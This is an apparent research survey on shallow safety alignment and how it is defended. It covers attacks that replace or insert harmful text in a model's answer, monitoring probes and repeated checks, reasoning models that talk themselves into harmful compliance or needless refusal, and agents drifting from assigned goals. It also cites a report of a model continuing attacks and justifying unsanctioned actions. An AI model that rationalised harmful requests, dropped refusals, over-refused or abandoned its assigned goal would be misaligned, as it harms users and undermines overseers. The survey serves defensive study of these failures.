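Further tests confirm that the first five positions matter most. With weak resistance at every position, the model still gave harmful answers 86.2% of the time after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Strong resistance at every position reduced this to 0.5%, but the model learned harmless new tasks less well. The loss was greatest in grade-school mathematics, where the model solved 2.1% of test problems after fine-tuning, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 37.4% when only the first five positions had strong resistance.

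The penalty accounts for less of the result in the last row of the table, because the protected runs also used a warm-up, which keeps the first ten updates small. On the dialogue summaries, the warm-up alone reduced harmful answers to 3.8%, while the penalty alone left them at 23.1%. The penalty clearly mattered against harmful examples, where the warm-up alone left 89.4% of answers harmful. But even there the penalty needed the warm-up, and without it 29.1% of answers were harmful. This is because the weight in the formula starts at 1, so large early updates can overwrite the opening before the penalty takes effect.

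### Two remedies with opposite lessons

Recovery training teaches the model what to do if the opening fails, which is an argument against relying on the start. But the penalty on early change supports concentrating there, because protecting five tokens preserved most of the model's safety while leaving the rest of its output free to change.

Both lessons follow from shallow alignment, but they apply to different threats. The penalty helps when the model writes its own opening and later training could change it. It does little against an opening written by someone else, because it barely constrains the later tokens. Recovery training helps with replaced openings but gives limited protection against further training. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the recovery-trained Llama gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time. Adding the penalty and warm-up reduced this to 5.2%, about the same as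 the 4.6% achieved with the penalty and warm-up alone.

Gu and colleagues go furthest in applying the lesson about the start of an answer. They collect a model's refusals, note the first token of each, and make the model begin every answer with a token drawn from that collection. For the safety-trained Llama, the token was always "I" in a test with 50 harmful requests. They report that this single token substantially reduces harmful output under eight kinds of attack while keeping the models useful. In English, "I" can begin an offer of help as easily as a refusal, so a reader can't tell from it whether the answer will be safe, and its effect depends on what the model learned in training.

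Lyu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for the opposite conclusion. They let Llama's answer begin with a genuine refusal, inserted a short harmful passage at a random later point, and had the model continue. They compared three kinds of additional safety training, using inserted passages and replaced openings of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Additional training | Harmful after a replaced opening | Harmful after an insertion into a refusal |
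|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% to 84.3% | 76.6% to 85.8% |
| Recovery from bad openings | 3.8% to 20.9% | 18.4% to 34.3% |
| Recovery from insertions at any point | 6.5% to 21.2% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

With ordinary safety training, a safe opening gave almost no protection if harmful text appeared later in the answer. Training the model to recover from harmful openings helped, but the ability carried over only partly to other positions. For the third row, Lyu and colleagues tried 32 insertion points in each refusal and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. The model learned to recover wherever the harmful text began.

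These tests show that a supervisor who has approved the opening of an answer can't assume that the model will continue in line with it. The researchers wrote the harmful text in every test, so the results don't measure how often a model abandons a refusal on its own.

### Longer openings and repeated checks

Qi and colleagues tested a model that had learned to recover from harmful openings of up to 100 tokens, but the openings in their tests were at most 40 tokens long. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. They let each model continue and looked for a refusal in the next 50 tokens. Without extra protection, an opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% on one benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, resisted better but still refused less than 25% of the time after an opening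 of 100 tokens.

Recovery training delayed the failure but did not prevent it. The refusal rate fell steadily as the opening grew, averaging about 40% at 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe an arms race in which an attacker only has to write a longer opening than the developer trained for.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Any-Depth Alignment, checks the answer repeatedly as the model writes it. In a chat system, a few special tokens mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. During safety training, refusals come directly after this marker. Any-Depth Alignment inserts the marker again partway through the answer, for example every 100 tokens, which prompts the model to start a new answer with the harmful text already in its context.

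The method has two versions. In the first, called rethinking, the system makes a temporary copy of the conversation, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If the model refuses, the system stops the answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the model continue the original answer. In the second, a linear probe reads the model's activations at the inserted marker and classifies the answer as harmful or harmless, so the model doesn't need to write anything after the marker. SafeThink also checks repeatedly, but it uses a separate safety model and corrects the reasoning instead of stopping the answer.

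The next table gives results for Gemma-2-9B. The first column of figures is the average over four sets of harmful requests. The second is for XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

| Defence | Refused after a 500-token harmful opening | Harmless requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 55.6% | 12.8% |
| Separate safety model (IBM Granite Guardian) | 98.0% | 8.6% |
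| Repeated checks, rethinking | 87.2% | 6.2% |
| Repeated checks, probe | 99.9% | 0.4% |

The last three figures for harmless requests count only false alarms from the checks. Gemma also refuses some harmless requests on its own, so the total share refused could reach about 20% with rethinking and 14% with the probe. On seven ordinary benchmarks in areas such as mathematics and programming, rethinking wrongly stopped at most 0.6% of answers and the probe at most 1.8%.

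Evidence is mixed on whether recovery training makes models refuse more harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues write that it often led models to refuse them at double-digit rates, but in this table the recovery-trained Gemma refuses slightly fewer than the original. They report an increase for Llama-2.

Rethinking depends on good safety training, since the model has to refuse when given a second chance. On Claude Sonnet 4, rethinking restored refusals to at least 90% at every length tested. It helped Ministral-8B, a model with weaker safety training, much less. Attacks that disguise a harmful request succeeded against Ministral 98% of the time without a defence, 60% with rethinking and 2% with the probe. The probe could apparently detect harmful content that the model would not refuse.

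However, the probe's near-perfect score on long openings may overstate how well it works. According to an appendix, its harmful training examples came from a GPT model deliberately made unsafe, and the openings used in the test had a similar origin, so the probe may have learned something about that model's style. Its results against disguised requests are stronger evidence because the models under test wrote the harmful text themselves.

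The checks also remained more effective than recovery training after later fine-tuning. After 50 updates on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate fell from 90% to 10% for openings of 100 tokens. With the probe, the refusal rate was still above 99% after 1,000 updates.

Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is. A separate safety model that rereads the whole text needs nearly half a second for an answer of 10,000 tokens. But some harmful words may reach the user before the next check, and the probe needs access to the model's activations. The method also works only if the operator leaves the checks on, and a person running an open model can turn them off.

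Any-Depth Alignment gives the model new starting points throughout its answer and relies on the model's tendency to refuse at a starting point. It doesn't make the safety training any deeper, so a supervisor who uses it is still supervising starts, but many times in each answer.

### Deciding before the reply begins

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, accept that a short opening controls the rest and try to put a better decision in that opening. They address conversations in which a user spreads a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent, so that by the last message a helpful reply can seem the natural continuation.

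Their model writes three things at every turn. It first assesses what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm. It then writes a decision, to comply or refuse, and only after that does it reply. The reward in reinforcement learning depends on the decision in the last turn:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the decision is right and the reply is not empty} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

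The developers know whether each training conversation came from a harmful or a harmless request, so a simple program can check the decision without anyone judging the reply. The reply must not be empty, because otherwise the model could earn the reward by writing "refuse" and stopping.

| Model and defence | Safe replies, five test sets | Safe replies, human-written attacks only | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
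|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 59.9% | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-part format | 66.3% | 44.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, format and training | 90.4% | 58.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 46.1% | 22.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, three-part format | 71.8% | 46.9% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, format and training | 93.4% | 75.2% | 26.4% |

The best competing defences trained on the same conversations averaged 86.3% safe replies for Llama and 85.7% for Qwen. On a second set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen, a larger loss of helpfulness than the "modest" one Ma and colleagues describe. Attacks written by people still succeeded against the trained Llama more than 40% of the time. The attacks followed fixed scripts, so an attacker who adapts to the model's replies might do better.

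The written decision contributed more to safety than the assessment. In a variant that used an AI judge for the reward, removing the decision lowered safety on every test set, and the model did worse against human-written attacks than with no defence. Removing the assessment lowered safety much less, although the model then refused more harmless requests.

Ma and colleagues tested whether the decision controls the reply by overwriting the decision in 104 harmful conversations. When they changed it to "refuse", even models without the new training always replied safely. When they changed it to "comply", those models became much less safe, but the trained models still replied safely far more often than they did. Training had therefore improved the reply as well as the decision, even though the reward checked only the decision.

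The effect of training is still concentrated near the start. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment, peaked around the decision and faded during the reply. In a final test, Ma and colleagues kept a decision to refuse but replaced the first words of the reply with harmful text. A few harmful tokens removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama stayed safer, and its safety declined gradually, but the trained Qwen was only slightly safer than its untrained version.

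Ma and colleagues designed the method for users who control only their own messages and can't replace the model's words. When a service keeps control of the model's output, an explicit decision gives the supervisor a short, readable opening to check and reward. If the model's own text may go wrong after that decision, the supervisor also needs recovery training or repeated checks. Developers can extend recovery training to a chain of thought by starting the examples from flawed reasoning instead of a harmful answer.

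## How reasoning drifts away from a sound start

Qi and colleagues, among others, tested safety training with attacks that replaced the opening of an answer or inserted harmful text later. A reasoning model can also start well and end badly without any interference. It may argue itself out of a correct judgement, drift from it in small steps, or keep it until the end of the reasoning and then give an answer that contradicts it. Any of these can happen within one response, whereas an agent may lose its assigned goal over a long series of actions.

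### Models that talk themselves into complying

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied open models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The training data were harmless, but the models became much less safe. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 plainly harmful requests, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the versions with reasoning training did so 60% to 95% of the time.

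Yong and Bach use the term "self-jailbreaking" for reasoning in which a model gets around its own safety training without the user trying to trick it. For example, when a user asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card information from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. Other models looked for legal exceptions or decided that a request was hypothetical. Such reasoning preceded roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

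The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the reasoning correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them only to classify them. The models hadn't copied their excuses from the training data. One of them, s1.1, learned to reason from 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of its usual phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples.

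The researchers then identified two patterns in the activations of the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, one that tracks willingness to comply and another that tracks how harmful the model takes the request to be. When a user asked how to create a website promoting white supremacy, the model wrote within its first six sentences that this was illegal in many places. It later wrote, "Maybe the user is just curious or maybe it's for a story". By the twentieth sentence, its compliance score had risen substantially and its perceived-harm score had fallen.

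To test whether the excuses caused such shifts, Yong and Bach had the model rewrite each excuse in 102 traces until it wrote something else. On average, the original sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived-harm score by 2.9, while the replacements hardly changed either. Artificially raising perceived harm after an excuse also brought back refusals.

The rewriting test measured activations, so it doesn't show how often an excuse changes the answer. Ri and colleagues found the places where a model's reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 responses from before and after each switch. In about 74% of cases, at least 95% of the responses already agreed before the switch. Some apparent self-persuasion may therefore be text that the model writes when the outcome is already settled.

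Switching reasoning on and off in the same model isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing models with different training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did this with four sizes of Qwen3 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points. In a similar test by Ri and colleagues, reasoning changed the usual response to at most 30% of requests. It made three models more willing to comply with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B more cautious about both.

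These effects are far smaller than the jump that Yong and Bach measured, so reasoning training may have caused much of that jump by making the models more compliant in general. In s1.1, the compliance score was already high at the last token of the request, before any reasoning. But Yong and Bach cite a finding that reasoning models become substantially safer when forced not to think, so the written reasoning probably contributes too.

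### Recognising harm and answering anyway

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, divided each chain of thought into noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing a response. They gave models 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had noticed the harm and then overridden its own judgement. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%.

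These shares are higher than Yong and Bach's partly because Mao and colleagues use a broader definition. Across five models, in 57% to 59% of their cases the model assumed that adding a warning would make a harmful answer acceptable. In another 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as innocent, and the rest involved faulty logic. A model that answers with a warning still regards the request as harmful but wrongly decides to answer it, so teaching it to recognise harm better wouldn't help.

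Yong and Bach greatly reduced harmful answers from s1.1 by retraining it with 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety added to its original 1,000. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and solved mathematics and science problems as well as before. It still made excuses in about 37% of the traces that ended safely, but it no longer acted on them. A monitor that flagged every excuse would therefore raise many false alarms.

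Mao and colleagues instead corrected the part of the reasoning that had gone wrong. In one version of their method, the model rewrites its analysis and choice of response but keeps its original recognition of the risk. In the other, it keeps all the original reasoning and adds a self-check that corrects the mistake. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected traces. The table gives averages for Qwen3-32B over five safety benchmarks and four reasoning benchmarks. STAR-1 and SafeKey are earlier training methods.

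| Training | Attack success rate | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |
| Rewritten analysis | 6.1% | 84.9% |
| Added self-check | 9.9% | 83.6% |

The comparison with STAR-1 is uneven because STAR-1 has 1,000 examples, while Mao and colleagues started from 15,000 harmful requests. These benchmarks also don't measure whether the corrected models refuse more harmless requests.

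The self-check version needs the model's faulty reasoning as context, but the model must not learn to produce that reasoning. Mao and colleagues therefore trained it only on the self-check and the answer. When they trained Qwen3-8B on the whole trace instead, the success rate of one automated attack rose from 26.8% to 59.8%.

### Small deviations that grow

Reasoning may also go wrong without a clear excuse. *AdvChain* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "snowball effect", in which a small deviation grows over later steps because the model has never learned to correct it. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o score every step of two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (clearly harmful). In the traces they selected, which began safely and ended in a harmful answer, the average score was often below 1.5 at the start and frequently above 4 near the end.

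Reasoning can also drift toward needless refusal. Zhu and colleagues selected harmless requests that the models had started to help with but eventually refused. On a scale where 5 is actively helpful, the average score started above 4.5 and often fell below 2 in the second half of the reasoning, as unnecessary worries about safety led the models to refuse.

These averages show that the change came after the opening, but they don't prove that it was gradual. The researchers chose traces that started at one end of the scale and finished at the other, so the averages were certain to rise or fall. If every trace jumped from 1 to 5 in a single step, each at a different point, the average would still climb smoothly. Macar and colleagues' experiment with the professor's hint is better evidence that a bias can build up over many plausible sentences, though it didn't concern safety.

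AdvChain trains a model to recover from both kinds of drift. For a harmful request, a stronger model takes a sound refusal and inserts a passage that begins to justify helping, then adds a correction and returns to the original reasoning. For a harmless request, it inserts a wrong decision to refuse, then a correction that brings the reasoning back to helping. The training set has 800 examples with harmful requests and 200 with harmless ones. In terms of the two-state model, the aim is to raise the chance of returning to course.

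The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model. Other researchers trained the RealSafe-R1 version on 15,000 safety examples, while STAR-1 and AdvChain used 1,000 each.

| Training | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | Altered reasoning | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 26.0% | 74.7% | 16.8% |
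| STAR-1 | 8.0% | 17.3% | 54.7% | 42.0% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 14.7% | 66.4% |
| AdvChain | 4.5% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 18.0% |

The first three columns of figures are attack success rates. In the altered-reasoning test, a stronger model inserted a thought that turned a safe trace towards compliance, and the model under test had to continue from there. This closely resembles AdvChain's training examples, so the test favours it. The other columns are more relevant to unprovoked drift. In those columns, AdvChain came close to the safety of RealSafe-R1 while refusing harmless requests barely more often than the untrained model.

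Using more examples of resisting temptation lowered the attack success rate, and using more examples of overcoming needless worry lowered over-refusal. Unlike Mao and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on the inserted mistakes as well as the corrections. Excluding the faulty text from training helped a lot in Mao and colleagues' experiment, so AdvChain might also work better that way.

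### A refusal that disappears at the end

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for drift in models' activations instead of their text. They trained a linear probe to estimate the probability of a refusal from the activations $h$ at one token:

$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to the training examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The 256 training examples came from the final token of two kinds of text: harmful requests with refusals, and ordinary requests with normal answers. The probe classified more than 95% of new examples correctly.

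Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token, from the start of a harmful request to the end of the reasoning. In several models with poor safety, the score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and the thinking version of Qwen3, showed little or no drop.

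Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling the 3% of heads that lowered the refusal score most brought attack success rates below 10%. This is stronger evidence than the probe scores alone, because disabling the heads changed the model's behaviour. But they warn that disabling heads can harm the model's other abilities, and they propose fine-tuning as the more practical repair.

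Their method chooses training examples by the size of the drop. If $I$ is the plateau score for a request and $I'$ is the score at the end, the misalignment score is $I - I'$. They kept the 700 examples with the highest scores, or 1.7% of the roughly 40,000 safety examples in WildJailbreak's training set. The table shows attack success rates for two distilled DeepSeek models.

| Training examples | JailbreakBench, 8B model | JailbreakBench, 7B model | WildJailbreak, 8B model | WildJailbreak, 7B model |
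|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety model | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the improvement and did slightly less damage to general knowledge. The 8B model's accuracy on the MMLU-Pro benchmark fell from 42.7% to 41.7%, compared with 40.7% after training on the full set. But the baselines don't include 700 examples chosen at random. Since 50 examples were enough for Yong and Bach, a small random sample might also have worked well, so it is unclear how much choosing by the cliff helped.

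### What a probe shows about intention

Yin and colleagues describe the plateau as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses, but the probe score by itself shows only that the activations resemble those that accompanied refusals in the training examples. All of those refusals followed harmful requests and all the normal answers followed ordinary ones, so the probe may partly detect a harmful subject. A model could then score highly throughout its reasoning because it was thinking about a crime, whether or not it was going to refuse.

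A fairer probe would learn only from harmful requests, comparing those the model refused with those it answered, so that the subject is harmful in both groups. It should also learn from tokens throughout the reasoning, because a pattern that signals refusal at the final token may mean something else halfway through.

Behaviour is better evidence of what the model would have done. Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the models answer at once, which reduced the cliff and increased refusals. This suggests that the models really were more likely to refuse earlier. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that two distilled DeepSeek models could respond differently after the same complete reasoning, which also suggests that the decision is still open when the reasoning ends.

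Ri and colleagues' probes could predict refusal from the first reasoning token. This seems to conflict with a refusal that survives until the last token, but their models included Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, and Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in those families. Ri and colleagues also found that the internal states behind eventual refusals and eventual compliance were easy to tell apart at the start and end of reasoning, but harder in the middle. For most of its reasoning, a model that will comply may therefore look much like one that will refuse.

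A probe can support a prediction, and interventions can show which parts of the model affect the result. Both are possible even if the model never had an intention in the human sense, meaning a plan that it understood and then abandoned. A supervisor who only needs to stop the harmful answer can use the probe's signal without knowing whether the model had such an intention.

### Losing a correct answer by thinking further

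In mathematics, researchers can measure drift directly because each answer is right or wrong. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, define it through the answer the model would give if someone stopped it. Let $c_t$ be the probability that this answer is correct at step $t$. The drift is the expected change in that probability over the next step, given everything written so far:

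$$b_t = \mathbb{E}[\,c_{t+1} - c_t \mid \text{text up to step } t\,]$$

Suppose the current answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the next step is equally likely to raise this to 90% or lower it to 40%. The expected chance after the step is 65%, so the drift is −15 percentage points. A step that lowers the chance is not drift if it was just as likely to raise the chance by the same amount.

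Let $f_t$ be the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Adding up the expected drift over all the remaining steps gives the difference between the two probabilities:

$$f_t - c_t = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s \;\Big|\; \text{text up to step } t\Big]$$

If the final answer has a 50% chance of being right, the model should stop when its current answer has a 75% chance of being right and continue when that chance is 25%. A supervisor who knows only the final answer's chance can't tell whether the model should stop or continue.

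This matters for process reward models that score a step by how often continuations from it succeed, because that score estimates only $f_t$. A perfect estimate of $f_t$ already accounts for what is likely to happen later, so its expected change from one step to the next is zero. A steady score is therefore not evidence that further reasoning is harmless.

Zhou and colleagues found that harmful overthinking, in which a model loses a correct answer by continuing to reason, occurs but is rare. They sampled four continuations from each of 379 points at which a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model already had the right answer to a competition problem. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. At 348 of the points, all four continuations kept the right answer. The losses were concentrated in a few problems, and in a larger sample of reasoning chains, ten problems accounted for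 40% of the losses.

Using the correct answers to stop each chain at the best moment would have raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for this model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical stopping rules in the tests raised accuracy while using fewer tokens.

Overthinking can look much more common than it is. Researchers often plot the accuracy of the chains still running at each length, and this tends to fall as the chains get longer. Suppose three of four chains have the right answer, and two of those three finish. Accuracy among the unfinished chains drops from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, while the chains that kept going improved by 20 points.

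A sudden change in the current answer may also be temporary, so stopping the model as soon as its answer changes can be a mistake. At 90 points where the smaller model had the right answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a false claim that it had made an error and that some wrong answer was correct. The model was then right 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when allowed to continue, almost the same as without the false claim.

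All these figures come from mathematics and from models with at most 8 billion parameters. Researchers could measure drift in safety the same way, replacing "correct" with "safe". This drift would probably be larger in models like those that Yong and Bach studied, which often recognised a harm but still reasoned their way to a harmful answer.

### Training recovery from the model's own mistakes

AdvChain's mistakes come from another model, so they may differ from the ones that the trained model makes itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, address this by collecting a model's own unsafe reasoning during reinforcement learning. Their method works as follows:

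1. The model reasons about a request while a separate guard model labels each token safe or unsafe, taking account of all the reasoning up to that point.
2. If two labels in a row are unsafe, the system cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and stores everything up to there.
3. The model later starts new attempts from the stored text and has to find its own way back.
4. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is safe and, for a harmless request, is not a refusal. Otherwise it earns 0.

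The store has a fixed size and discards its oldest entries, so the examples change as the model improves. If an attempt began with a stored mistake, the system doesn't store unsafe text from it, because doing so could compound errors.

Self-ReSET combines supervision of steps and results. The guard model's judgment of a step determines where practice begins, but the reward depends only on the final answer. The main worry about rewarding a chain of thought is that the model will write reasoning to pass the guard's check, and here it has no direct incentive to do so. The developer also doesn't have to write any corrections.

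The table compares it with DAPO, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with no stored mistakes, and with RECAP, which starts some attempts from a fixed set of unsafe reasoning. WildJailbreak and Fortress contain disguised attacks. Higher figures are better throughout.

| Model and training | Safe on WildJailbreak | Safe on Fortress | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
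| Distilled DeepSeek 7B, none | 48.1% | 49.6% | 91.2% | 51.9% |
| with DAPO | 70.5% | 66.4% | 95.2% | 50.2% |
| with RECAP | 74.9% | 69.5% | 94.0% | 52.1% |
| with Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 82.4% | 96.4% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 56.0% | 48.9% | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| with DAPO | 82.8% | 62.7% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| with RECAP | 80.2% | 62.5% | 96.2% | 62.1% |
| with Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 77.2% | 96.4% | 62.3% |

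Training with the fixed mistakes made Qwen3-8B no safer than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but training with the model's own mistakes made it much safer. On HarmBench's plain harmful requests, Qwen3-8B was safe 98.1% of the time after Self-ReSET and 89.0% after DAPO, but the DeepSeek model did no better with Self-ReSET (85.1%) than with DAPO (86.1%).

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models had learned to recover from unsafe reasoning. Among traces that the guard model flagged as unsafe, a larger share ended in a safe answer after Self-ReSET than after the other reinforcement learning methods. The improvement held when the models had to continue from unsafe openings of different lengths, but it was much weaker when the unsafe reasoning gradually played down the harm. In that case, the two distilled DeepSeek models trained with Self-ReSET gave safe answers only 23.5% and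 37% of the time, although no other method exceeded 10.5%.

If the guard model misses an unsafe turn because it looks reasonable, the system never stores that turn for practice. The reward for the final answer can still discourage such failures, but the model then has to learn from complete attempts, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen and Gao (2026) apply a similar idea outside safety by having a model continue from the openings of its own failed attempts until it reaches a valid solution.

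### What each check would have caught

None of these experiments compared supervising the opening, the steps and the result on the same failures. The table gives the likely outcome of each check, assuming the supervisor reads the text but not the activations.

| Failure | Opening | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model excuses a harmful request | Misses it | Catches it if the checker rejects the excuse | Catches it |
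| Small deviations lead to a harmful answer | Misses it | Catches it late, or earlier by comparing steps with the start | Catches it |
| Small worries lead to a needless refusal | Misses it | Catches it only if the checker also scores helpfulness | Misses it if the check is only for harm |
| The model drops a refusal at the very end | Misses it | Probably misses it | Catches it |
| The model loses a correct answer | Misses it | Catches it if the checker spots the faulty step | Catches it only if the answer is known |

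Checking only the opening misses the failures in every row because, by definition, they all start soundly. How much this matters depends on how common such failures are. A supervisor of the small mathematics model would rarely be wrong to trust a correct early answer, but one who trusted DeepSeek-R1's recognition of harm would have missed most of its unsafe answers on WildJailbreak.

Checking the steps requires a standard for judging them. *HarmThoughts* (2026) offers one by giving each sentence of a reasoning trace one of 16 labels, according to whether it moves towards harmful compliance, away from it or neither. Such labels could flag an excuse as soon as the model writes it. They would help less with the refusal cliff, because the change happens at a marker whose wording is the same in every trace. A supervisor with access to the activations could instead run a probe at that marker, just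 before the answer begins.

Checking a chatbot's answer before the user sees it would stop most of the harmful cases in the table. It wouldn't stop harm from reasoning that the user can read, so Latif and colleagues judge the trace as well as the answer. The check also comes too late for an agent that acts while it reasons. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at AISI in July 2026, found that models sometimes considered the harm to real people or systems and continued an attack anyway. Anthropic's Mythos 5 often justified its unsanctioned actions with invalid arguments, more often than any other model in the comparison.

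## Goal drift in long agent tasks

Researchers use the term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned objective over time. Reasoning can drift within a single response, but an agent that works for hours has more opportunities to drift. It keeps receiving new information from files, websites and people, and some of it is a good reason to change plans. The agent may also start treating a subgoal as the goal itself. Meanwhile, the original instruction becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. An instruction of 500 tokens is half of a 1,000-token context but only 0.5% of a 100,000-token one.

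### A trading agent under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. Each step represented one quarter, in which the agent read news and forecasts, looked up companies' carbon emissions, and traded stocks. Its system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of the context, told it either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. These goals conflicted because the fast-growing companies were also the heavy emitters.

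For 30 quarters, the researchers fed the agent news articles and investors' emails in favour of the competing goal. None of these ordered it to change its goal. They scored the agent by comparing each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in line with its assigned goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the share under pressure. If the share falls from 90% to 65%, the drift score is 0.25.

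All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. With profit as the goal, the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more, scoring above 0.9, than the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which scored between 0.5 and 0.6. But drift nearly disappeared when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. On this evidence alone, a well-written starting instruction would be enough.

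In a harder version of the test, the agent had to change goals partway through. The prompt told it to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The first phase lasted up to 64 quarters. Across 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks once the goal changed, even after more than 90,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters.

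Arike and colleagues also scored drift through inaction, measured as how much more of the final portfolio remained in high-emission stocks than in the baseline. Drift through inaction was consistently higher than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. A supervisor who checked only new purchases would have approved them all and missed the failure to sell.

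To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift went away, so distance from the instruction explains little of it. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced all the agent's replies with a nonsense sentence. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be the most affected. The agents seem to imitate whatever they appear to have been doing.

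Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also buys nothing, so it gets the maximum score without having adopted the competing goal. They also had the strongest and weakest models continue each other's histories. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Claude bought some wrong stocks for the first time when it continued GPT-4o mini's.

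### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) turned the exchange of histories into a test of newer models. They used the same simulated fund, ran each experiment ten times, and scored the current portfolio, so an agent could bring its score back to zero by correcting its holdings. Under direct pressure for 30 quarters, GPT-4o mini drifted, while all the newer models stayed close to zero.

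The researchers then gave the newer models a 30-quarter history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit towards low emissions, and let them manage the fund for ten more quarters. In a second test, the history covered 32 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had a temporary goal of low emissions, and ten more in which it should have been pursuing profit. In a third, each model continued its own history. After the model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions.

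| Model | Recovered from drift under pressure | Recovered after the 32-quarter phase | Adopted the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Consistently | Consistently | Reliably |
| GPT-5 mini | Consistently | Not consistently | Reliably |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Partly | Not consistently | Reliably |
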